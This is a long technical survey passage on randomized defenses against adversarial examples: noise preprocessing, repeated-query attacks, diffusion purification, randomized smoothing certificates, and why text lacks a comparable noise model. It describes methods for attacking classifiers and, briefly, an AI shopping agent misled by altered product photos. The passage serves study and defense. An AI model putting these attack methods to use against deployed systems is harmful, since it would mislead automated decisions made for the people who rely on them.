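Noise makes the classifier more robust by the measure in the third column, which Gao and colleagues use, but each step that restores clean accuracy removes some of the gain. They prove that this happens throughout as the threshold moves from 0 to 1, for noise of variance 1 and a budget of 1. Noise raises the survival rate only because it makes the classifier get the borderline cases wrong before any attack. When every error counts, as in the last column, the noisy versions do worse under attack than the classifier with no defense.

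The example differs from image classification in two ways. First, its input lies on a line, so the attacker always knows which way to push. With thousands of pixels, noise can hide that direction. Second, its rule has a single threshold, so a vote over noisy copies restores the rule exactly. An image classifier's boundary is irregular, with small pockets where the label is wrong, and a vote can smooth some of them away. The voted classifier may then be more robust than the original, but the gain comes from averaging over nearby points, not from keeping the draws secret.

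To test whether the trade-off appears in real networks, Gao and colleagues used a network with 96.9% clean accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to the input, including blurring, swirling and added noise, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. They ran the same attack, with 200 rounds, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and no averaging, before and after retraining the network on transformed images. Retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Much of the robustness was lost before clean accuracy had fully recovered, so stopping the retraining early would not have preserved it.

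With Gaussian noise the loss was smaller. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives figures for CIFAR-10, where the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label. The noise level is the standard deviation on the 0-to-1 colour scale:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before retraining | Attack success before retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining | Attack success after retraining |
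|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

The zeros don't show robustness, since a classifier with ten labels and an accuracy of 10 to 12% is practically guessing. In the retrained networks, attack success falls from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise grows, even though these networks have learned to cope with the noise and the attacker averaged 20 draws per round. Training and voting with heavy noise therefore seem to give some protection, although an attack that accepted any wrong label would have done better, and clean accuracy drops by 27 points over the same range of noise.

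### Trying again, and freezing the random numbers

Fresh randomness on each query also gives the attacker another chance. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who resubmits the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent try, it is right N times in a row with probability p to the power N. For p = 0.9 and ten tries, that is 35%.

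If the defender draws the random numbers once and reuses them for every prediction, average accuracy on the first try is the same as with fresh draws. But out of 100 images that each have probability p = 0.9 of being classified correctly on a single try, about 90 will be classified correctly every time, whereas with fresh draws only about 35 would get through ten tries without an error. An attacker can therefore exploit fresh draws by resubmitting the same image until it is misclassified, which requires only the label, not gradients or scores. This assumes that one success is enough and that failed tries do the attacker little harm, which is true for someone resending junk mail but not for someone who gets locked out after three attempts.

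Voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If there are two labels and the classifier is right on 60% of noisy copies, a vote over 100 copies is right about 97% of the time. The chance that the vote is right on 100 tries in a row is only about 6%. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 copies of each test image, altered only by noise, and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. The random version lost accuracy as the number of tries grew and fell below the frozen version, even with 100 copies per vote.

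They then ran PGD against both versions of the same defense. With five or more copies per vote, the two had practically the same accuracy under attack, even though an attacker who knows the frozen noise can tailor the change to it. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining predictions at several points near the image. However, the mathematical guarantee available for votes over Gaussian noise requires fresh draws, so it doesn't cover the frozen version.

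When a defense has no randomness, evaluators can also check their attacks by brute force. An image with 3,072 colour values has too many possible changes to try them all, but an evaluator can pick between one and six random directions and search a grid of points along them. With six directions and nine positions in each, the full grid has 531,441 points. If this gradient-free search finds errors that PGD misses in the same small region, the gradients are probably misleading. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and has erratic gradients. Of the images for which any of their methods found an adversarial example, the grid search found one for 95% and a single run of PGD for 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. If a defense used fresh noise in every prediction, the search would also turn up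 points that the model misclassifies on one draw and classifies correctly on the next.

### Diffusion purification

The defense that seemed to benefit most from randomness is purification, in which the defender adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. The usual choice is a diffusion model, a network that developers train to remove noise from pictures and that can also produce new pictures from pure noise. *DiffPure*, published by Weili Nie and colleagues in 2022, is the best-known version. In the notation of Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, purification goes like this:

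1. Add Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation σ to the image x, which gives x + σz, where z is a list of standard normal random numbers. The adversarial change is still there, but much larger random changes now drown it out.
2. Ask the diffusion model for D, its best guess at the clean image behind the noise.
3. Move the noisy image part of the way toward D. To go from noise level s to a lower level r, the defender moves it by the fraction (s − r)/s, so going from 0.5 to 0.4 covers a fifth of the distance.
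4. Repeat the second and third steps until almost no noise is left. This can take hundreds of steps. Some versions add a little fresh noise each time.
5. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise level is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as noise increases, so enough noise will hide any small change. But noise also hides the content, and the model may rebuild a convincing picture of something else. In one of Nguyen's examples, an older diffusion model removed the bamboo stick from a photograph of a panda, and at higher noise it lost the panda too.

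Gao and colleagues did not test DiffPure because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. They argued instead that it fits their one-dimensional example, because its noise reduces invariance and its denoiser restores it, so a perfect denoiser would give no protection. But a denoiser that turned an adversarial image back into the original photograph would give protection, because it would correct the wrong label and leave the labels of clean images unchanged. Gao and colleagues recommend looking for defenses that vary only on adversarial inputs. Purification is an attempt at one, though experiments are needed to show how well it works.

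Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure with its initial noise fixed. Against their attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% when the defense alternated between two, and 88% with three. They point out that 67% is three quarters of the original figure, so most of the protection comes from the denoising. The other quarter is not negligible, but an attacker who faces only two patterns can compute the average over both, so the 16 points gained from the second pattern may come more from a weak attack than from real uncertainty.

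Later evaluations support that suspicion. Computing a gradient through hundreds of denoising steps normally means storing the network's internal values for all of them, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Nie and colleagues had used an approximation and reported an accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient. They store only the intermediate images and recompute the internal values of each step on the way back. This about doubles the running time, but the memory needed on the processor no longer grows with the number of steps. Their attacks average 20 draws per round, and they judge the result by averaging over 50 purifications of each attacked image:

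| Defense and test | Accuracy with approximate gradients | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 classifier, 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 classifier, 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier in the last row uses a different kind of generative model and refines each image over 1,500 steps. Its original evaluation relied on BPDA, which treats those steps as if they left the image unchanged. The ImageNet figures for exact gradients rest on only 100 images, but the losses are large everywhere. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure is now about 30 points behind the best adversarially trained networks. It still has some robustness, since an undefended network would be close to 0%.

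Du's results also show what the random draws themselves contribute. Classifying each image from a single purification keeps the randomness, while averaging over 50 removes most of it. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, averaging raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. An older type of diffusion purifier gained 7 points on clean images and lost 5 under attack. Gao's example predicts this pattern, but the changes are small. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.5, however, averaging raised both of DiffPure's accuracies, from 70.00% to 77.65% under attack. Du and colleagues explain that averaging strengthens whichever answer most purifications give, so it helps on images where the attack has only partly succeeded.

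Randomness makes measurements of robustness unreliable. Du and colleagues ran their test three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50. The choice of images may matter even more, because the same kind of attack on 510 images gave an accuracy of 41.76%.

Errors can also favour the attacker. If the evaluator checks the image after every round and counts the first wrong answer as a success, the attack benefits from repeated tries, like the persistent attacker in Lucas's paper. A defense that classifies an image correctly 97% of the time has a 95% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 100 checks. Du and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts inflated the success of DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification. Its developers reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues saved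 its final images and judged them over 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

Researchers still disagree about where the remaining robustness comes from. Yiming Liu and coauthors think it comes mainly from the randomness. *NADD* also relies on randomness, using far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the picture recognizable, the defender repeatedly pulls it toward a random point at a set distance from the input, close enough to preserve the content but far enough to keep the adversarial change from returning. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, about 2 points above the previous best. Their defense needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, so they could compute exact gradients. However, Du's group did not test it, and the results don't separate the effect of extra noise from that of better reconstruction.

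Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, show that a purifier can keep some robustness without randomness. Their defense uses a neural network to compress and decompress each image before classification. Some of these networks can replace detail lost in compression with realistic detail, such as the texture of leaves. With one such network, a ResNet-50 classifier kept 39.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 when the realism setting was high and 26.7% when it was low. With JPEG compression instead, it kept 5.2%. The attacks normally ran for 10 rounds, so longer ones might lower all these figures. But there were no random draws for an attacker to average over, and the realistic networks did better in every comparison.

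A test from November 2026 also allows a rough comparison between random and fixed transformations. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, studied an AI agent that looks at a page from a web shop and picks one of five products. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. These are the shares of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly:

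| Defense | Random? | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | No | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | Yes | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | Yes | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG and Gaussian noise, at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages by about the same amount, gave nearly the same protection, and both lost most of it once the attacker knew about them. The difference between 8.3% and 12.1% is well within the margin of error. The diffusion purifiers held up much better, but the attacker averaged only two draws per round for 60 rounds. Lin and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, and what happened to DiffPure is a good reason to do the same.

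### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness is more useful against query-based attacks than against the attackers discussed so far, who can compute gradients or just resubmit an input unchanged. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work for a wider audience, accept that randomness makes query-based attacks harder, especially if the attacker can make only a few queries. Lucas and colleagues also accept this, citing a 2019 benchmark by Yinpeng Dong and coauthors.

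A query-based attacker compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs to see whether a small change helped. Suppose a change lowers the average score for the true label by 0.01, while randomness gives individual scores a standard deviation of 0.05. If the attacker sends each version once, the comparison gives the wrong answer 44% of the time. Reducing that error rate to about 2% takes 200 queries per version, or 400 per comparison instead of two, and an attack may need thousands of comparisons. If the system returns only labels, the attacker has to search for the point where the label flips, but near that point the same input can get different labels from one query to the next. TextFooler ranks words by the same kind of score comparison, though deleting an important word often changes the score by far more than 0.01.

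This protection depends on limiting the number of queries. An attacker who can send millions can average out the noise or resubmit a borderline input until it gets through. Gao and colleagues add that, unless the defender keeps changing the transformations, an attacker may be able to infer them from the answers and then do the averaging on a private copy. Randomness also makes robustness harder to evaluate accurately, because it weakens query-based attacks, which are a good way to expose defenses that merely have misleading gradients.

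Some attackers don't need to query the target. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial images against a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using EOT with five draws and a budget of 4/255. They then submitted the images to eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier. The images fooled DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for ordinary PGD images made without any purifier, and the average over all eight purifiers was 79.5%. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the other purifiers' gradients, outputs or random draws. Wang and colleagues warn that switching at random between several defenses may fail for the same reason, since a single image can get past most of them.

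## Guarantees for images from Gaussian noise and majority vote

The accuracy figures for the defenses above hold only until someone finds a better attack. A defender who uses Gaussian noise and a majority vote can instead prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the form of this proof that most later work uses.

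They start with an ordinary network f, the base classifier, and use it to define a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

Here ε is the noise, an independent normal random number for each colour value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On the 0-to-1 colour scale, σ = 0.25 corresponds to 64 steps out of 255, which is much more than an attacker usually changes.

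### The certified radius

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most frequent label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels at least 99% of the noisy copies "ship", so the other labels share at most 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, R is at least 1.16. g therefore still returns "ship" after any change with a Euclidean length below 1.16. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate and R the certified radius.

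The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels, "ship" and "frog". In that case pB = 1 − pA, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If the attacker adds a change δ of length ‖δ‖, the noisy copies of the attacked image form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. We know that f answers "ship" on a share pA of the first cloud, and we want to know whether it does so on more than half of the second. Since f could be any function, the proof looks for the worst one:

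1. **Compare the clouds.** At any image z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.
2. **Find the worst classifier.** It must answer "ship" on a share pA of the first cloud and on as little as possible of the second. It therefore answers "ship" where the ratio is lowest, which means everywhere up to some threshold t along the direction of δ, and "frog" beyond it. Any other classifier with the same share of the first cloud swaps some images before the threshold for equally probable ones beyond it, and those count for more in the second cloud.
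3. **Find the threshold.** Measured along δ, positions in the first cloud follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The share below t is Φ(t/σ), which equals pA when t = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).
4. **Move to the second cloud.** Its mean is ‖δ‖ instead of 0, so the share below t is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is more than half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

The worst case is thus a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and the real network does at least as well. With more than two labels, the same argument in reverse shows that the runner-up's share of the second cloud is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound for the top label when ‖δ‖ = R. pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f might be the worst-case classifier.

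The proof uses nothing about f except how often it gives each label under the noise, so it works for a network of any size or design. The theorem covers every δ shorter than R, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights, the noise level and unlimited computing time. Expectation over transformation doesn't help the attacker either, because g is already defined over all possible draws of the noise.

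Others had already proved weaker guarantees. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues obtained the first certificates for ImageNet in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomized computation can depend on any one record in a database. Lecuyer's group applied the idea to small changes in an image, adding a layer of noise to the network and averaging its scores over many draws. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius. For the ship, their formula gives about 0.95, still less than the 1.16 from the stronger guarantee.

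### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the guessed label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

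The second step needs fresh copies because reusing those from the first would overestimate the probability of a label that won partly by luck. The procedure assumes the worst case for the runner-up, in which one other label gets all the remaining probability.

If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are labeled "ship", the lower bound on pA is just above 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is the 1.16 from the example. With 991 of 1,000 copies, the bound would be about 0.978 and the radius about 1.0. Even if all n copies get the same label, the bound stays below 1, at 0.001 to the power 1/n. The radius is then 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000, so a large radius requires either a great many copies or a lot of noise.

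Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. The defender can classify 100 noisy copies, return the most frequent label if its lead is statistically significant, and abstain otherwise. On ImageNet this took 0.15 seconds per image. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the system abstain even with a change inside the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a change of length 1.1 is inside that radius, but it may reduce the share of votes for "ship" to 55%. The smoothed classifier's answer is still "ship", but a 55 to 45 vote could easily be due to chance, so the system would probably abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

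### Results and costs on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 as the base classifier. These are the results at the best of three noise levels for each radius:

| Radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
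|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The original table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2. That must be a mistake, since 100,000 noisy copies can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level, and later papers pair the 19% with a clean accuracy of 44%.

These radii are small for images of this size. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, moves each value by two thirds of a step. Moving every value by 4 steps, the budget in several of the ImageNet tests described earlier, gives a length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

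The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, from about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. Even these figures require training the base classifier on noisy images. The theorem also applies to a network trained only on clean photographs, but pA is then usually too low to certify anything useful.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass, then lower its predictions by a margin measured on separate test images. On several image collections, certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of that from sampling. But the margin is reliable only for new images from the same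 source as the test images, which excludes attacked images. The certificate also applies to the slow vote, which this system replaces with the second network, an ordinary classifier that an attacker may be able to fool.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) saves time in another way, by treating most of the network as linear near the image and calculating the effect of the noise from that. On small devices this was up to 494 times faster than sampling. The resulting radii are not comparable with those from a sampled vote, because they depend on the accuracy of the linear approximation, and noise of σ = 0.25 or more is not a small disturbance.

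### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Because the theorem allows any base classifier, f can consist of two networks, one that removes the noise and one that classifies the cleaned image. The classifier then needs no special training. Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced this method in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), using denoisers they trained for the purpose. At radius 0.5 they certified 33% of ImageNet images, fewer than Cohen's group had with a classifier trained on noise.

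*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and combined it with a large ready-made classifier. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from the previous best of 57% to 71.1%, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so the only adjustment needed was to match the strength to σ. At training step t, a diffusion model receives √α·x plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α shrinks as t grows. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise of variance (1 − α)/α, so the defender picks the step at which this variance equals σ².

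DiffPure uses the same kind of denoiser but has no proof, because the proof depends on the vote over thousands of noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues also run the denoiser once per copy instead of hundreds of times, which is faster and, in their tests, more accurate. They suggest that a single pass already uses all the information the noisy image contains about the original, while each further step adds new noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that may be wrong.

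*DensePure* (2022) nevertheless got higher figures with ten denoising steps. It denoises each noisy copy 40 times with different random numbers and takes a vote among the 40 labels. The winning label counts as one answer from f, which the theorem allows to be random. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran both methods with a smaller classifier and fewer steps in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, and their results help to explain the difference. At radius 0.5, the single-pass denoiser certified 61.0% of images, while DensePure certified 57.0% with one denoised version of each copy and 64.6% with five. The extra steps seem to help only when the defender averages out the randomness they add. With five versions, certifying one image took 52 minutes.

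Lei and colleagues' own method merges the two networks into one, trained to represent clean and noisy versions of a photograph the same way. It certified an image in 1 minute 41 seconds. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the separate denoiser but retrain the classifier to cope with its errors. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the errors matter more as σ grows. They adjust the noise to increase the classifier's loss on the denoised image, much as PGD adjusts an image, and train the classifier on the result.

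These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet that the different groups reported:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (no denoiser) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
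| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The newer methods from 2025 have not clearly overtaken DensePure, though they need far less compute. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 74% could be off by about 9 points in either direction. The choice of classifier also matters a lot. Carlini's method scored 71.1% at radius 0.5 with a classifier 88.6% accurate on clean images, and 61.0% in Lei's test with one 81.35% accurate.

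The main alternative to smoothing is a network built so that its outputs can never change faster than its input. The gap between the top label's score and the next highest then gives a certified radius in one pass, with no sampling error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The certified accuracy was 8 points higher than that of earlier networks of this kind, but still well below the 37% Cohen reported for smoothing in 2019.

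Methods that denoise images still require choosing a noise level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested Carlini's method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25, it certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. With σ = 1, the figures were 32.2% and 19.3%. At radius 1.75, just enough to cover a change of 8/255 in every colour value, it certified only 7.3%. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy against attacks within the 8/255 limit. The gap overstates the difference in robustness, because a certificate at that radius also covers larger changes concentrated in a few pixels and holds against attacks not yet invented. Still, certificates from Gaussian noise are of little practical use for that limit.

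Sun and colleagues choose the noise level σ separately for each image. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. On ImageNet, their version certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 gave 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1 gave 47.8% and 24.0%. Choosing σ for each image is therefore a compromise for defenders who care about both small and large radii, but the best fixed σ certified more images at each radius.

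### What the proof needs from the noise

Three properties of Gaussian noise make these certificates possible. First, the noise can be arbitrarily small. If f can't recognize a ship at σ = 0.5, the defender can try 0.25 or 0.1 and accept a smaller certified radius. At some noise level, the noisy copies still look like ships and pA is high enough for a certificate.

The noise must also have the same form at every input. In the proof, the cloud around the attacked image is an exact copy of the first cloud, moved by δ. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows how easily a defender can break this condition. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the defender discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1 because f is unsure about it. Copies below −1 count as "left" and copies above 1 as "right". For the input −0.1, 18.4% of all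 copies count as "left" and 13.6% as "right", so "left" wins with 57.6% of the remaining votes. Putting 57.6% into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer flips at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies changes as the input moves. If the defender uses 18.4% and 13.6% as pA and pB instead, the radius is exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues found the same error in a released defense with a filter of this kind, where labels changed inside the supposedly certified radii.

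Finally, the clouds of nearby inputs must overlap. With σ = 0.5, two images at a distance of 0.25 have clouds that overlap by 80%, and the overlap approaches 100% as the images get closer. The labels f outputs on one cloud therefore limit the labels it can output on the other. If the clouds shared no points, f could label every point in the first "ship" and every point in the second "frog", so even pA = 1 would guarantee nothing about the attacked image.

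## Why pixel noise has no direct equivalent in text

The certificates for images need noise that can be arbitrarily small, has the same form at every input and overlaps for nearby inputs. Noise added to text does not automatically have any of these properties. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey, points out that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts and that an attacker cannot simply compute gradients for discrete input. Defenders also face these problems, and others.

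### There is no small step

A pixel value of 120 can become 121 without anyone noticing, but the smallest change to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol. Stored images are discrete too, but their colour values are ordered, and neighbouring values look almost the same. Text has no such fine scale. A tokenizer numbers its tokens, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so adding 1 to a token's number may produce an unrelated word.

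*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a reader can perceive any change to a text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) agree that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so they define a valid attack by what it must preserve, such as meaning or grammar.

A defender can make random edits to text rarer but not smaller. If the defender replaces each word of a 20-word review with probability 1%, about 82% of the copies come out unchanged, and most of the others have one whole word replaced. Weak Gaussian noise, by contrast, slightly changes every copy of an image.

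### Random edits can change the right answer

A photograph of a ship with moderate noise still shows a ship. In text, as Wang, Bao and colleagues note, inserting "not" before "happy" turns a positive sentence into a negative one. Random deletion can do the same by removing a "not" that was already there. If this happens in a few copies out of a hundred, it doesn't change the majority vote. Such changes matter more in short texts, where one or two words may decide the label. They can also harm training, because developers usually retrain the network on randomized inputs with the original labels. Some of those labels are now wrong, so the network learns to pay less attention to words such as "not".

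Replacing words only with synonyms should avoid this, but automatically collected synonyms are unreliable. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler's replacements, including one film review in which a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They asked people whether such changes preserved the meaning, and the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". Jin and colleagues checked that people gave the original and altered texts the same label, which is a weaker test because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative.

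Morris and colleagues then tightened the attack's constraints by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a similarity of 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and adding a grammar checker. People now agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same, but the attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. This suggests that few replacements preserve both meaning and grammar, which limits the defender's random edits as well as the attacker's chosen ones.

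Random misspellings do not solve the problem. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that random changes to characters can destroy the meaning of a request to a chatbot before there are enough of them for a useful guarantee.

### No single distance fits

For images, the maximum-change and Euclidean budgets are imperfect, but a small enough distance does mean that two pictures look alike. The usual distances for text don't have this property. Here are four ways to change the last word of "The guests were happy":

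| New ending | Word edits | Character edits | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hapy" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "unhappy" | 1 | 2 | No |
| "not happy" | 1 | 4 | No |
| "glad" | 1 | 5 | Yes |

Counting changed words gives all four the same distance. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. The synonym is farther from the original than either negation when edit distance is counted in characters. This measure is useful mainly for attacks that misspell words.

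Another option is to convert both texts into embeddings and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with nine embedding models. The headline's similarity to its negation was 0.93 to 0.97, but its similarity to a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent was only 0.82 to 0.95. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight of the models and the same in the ninth. Over a larger set of near-equivalent pairs, the paraphrase scored higher in 77% of cases. Cosine similarity therefore captures some information about meaning, but a threshold such as "similarity of at least 0.9" would allow many negations.

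Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. A misspelling usually raises perplexity, even if every reader understands the word. Changing "The guests were happy" to "The guests were not happy" reverses the meaning, but perplexity does not detect this because the new sentence is also fluent. Since perplexity describes a single text rather than the distance between two, attackers and evaluators use it as an extra condition alongside one of the other measures.

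These measures fail in different cases, so the right combination depends on the attacker's situation. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" is a small edit that keeps the line grammatical but alters its meaning. Starting the line with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. That suspicion matters to someone submitting a plagiarized essay, but it matters little to someone sharing an illegal document with readers who know it has been altered.

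Text can also change in length. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four operations on words. Substitution and reordering keep the length the same, insertion increases it, and deletion reduces it. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each number in the input, so the noisy copy always has the same length as the original. Inserting "Honestly" at the start of a 20-word review is a single edit, but it moves all 20 words to new positions. A position-by-position comparison would then find a difference almost everywhere.

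### Noise added to embeddings lands between words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A defender can add Gaussian noise to the embedding, but the result is almost never the embedding of any word. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied what happens when a program then picks the nearest word. They wanted to hide private details in documents, and their noise was not Gaussian, but it was equally likely to point in any direction. They expected to get the original word most often, then its close neighbours, then more distant words. Instead, they nearly always got either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. In a sample text, "diagnosed with depression" became "diagnosed with evanston", though "oak" more sensibly became "poplar".

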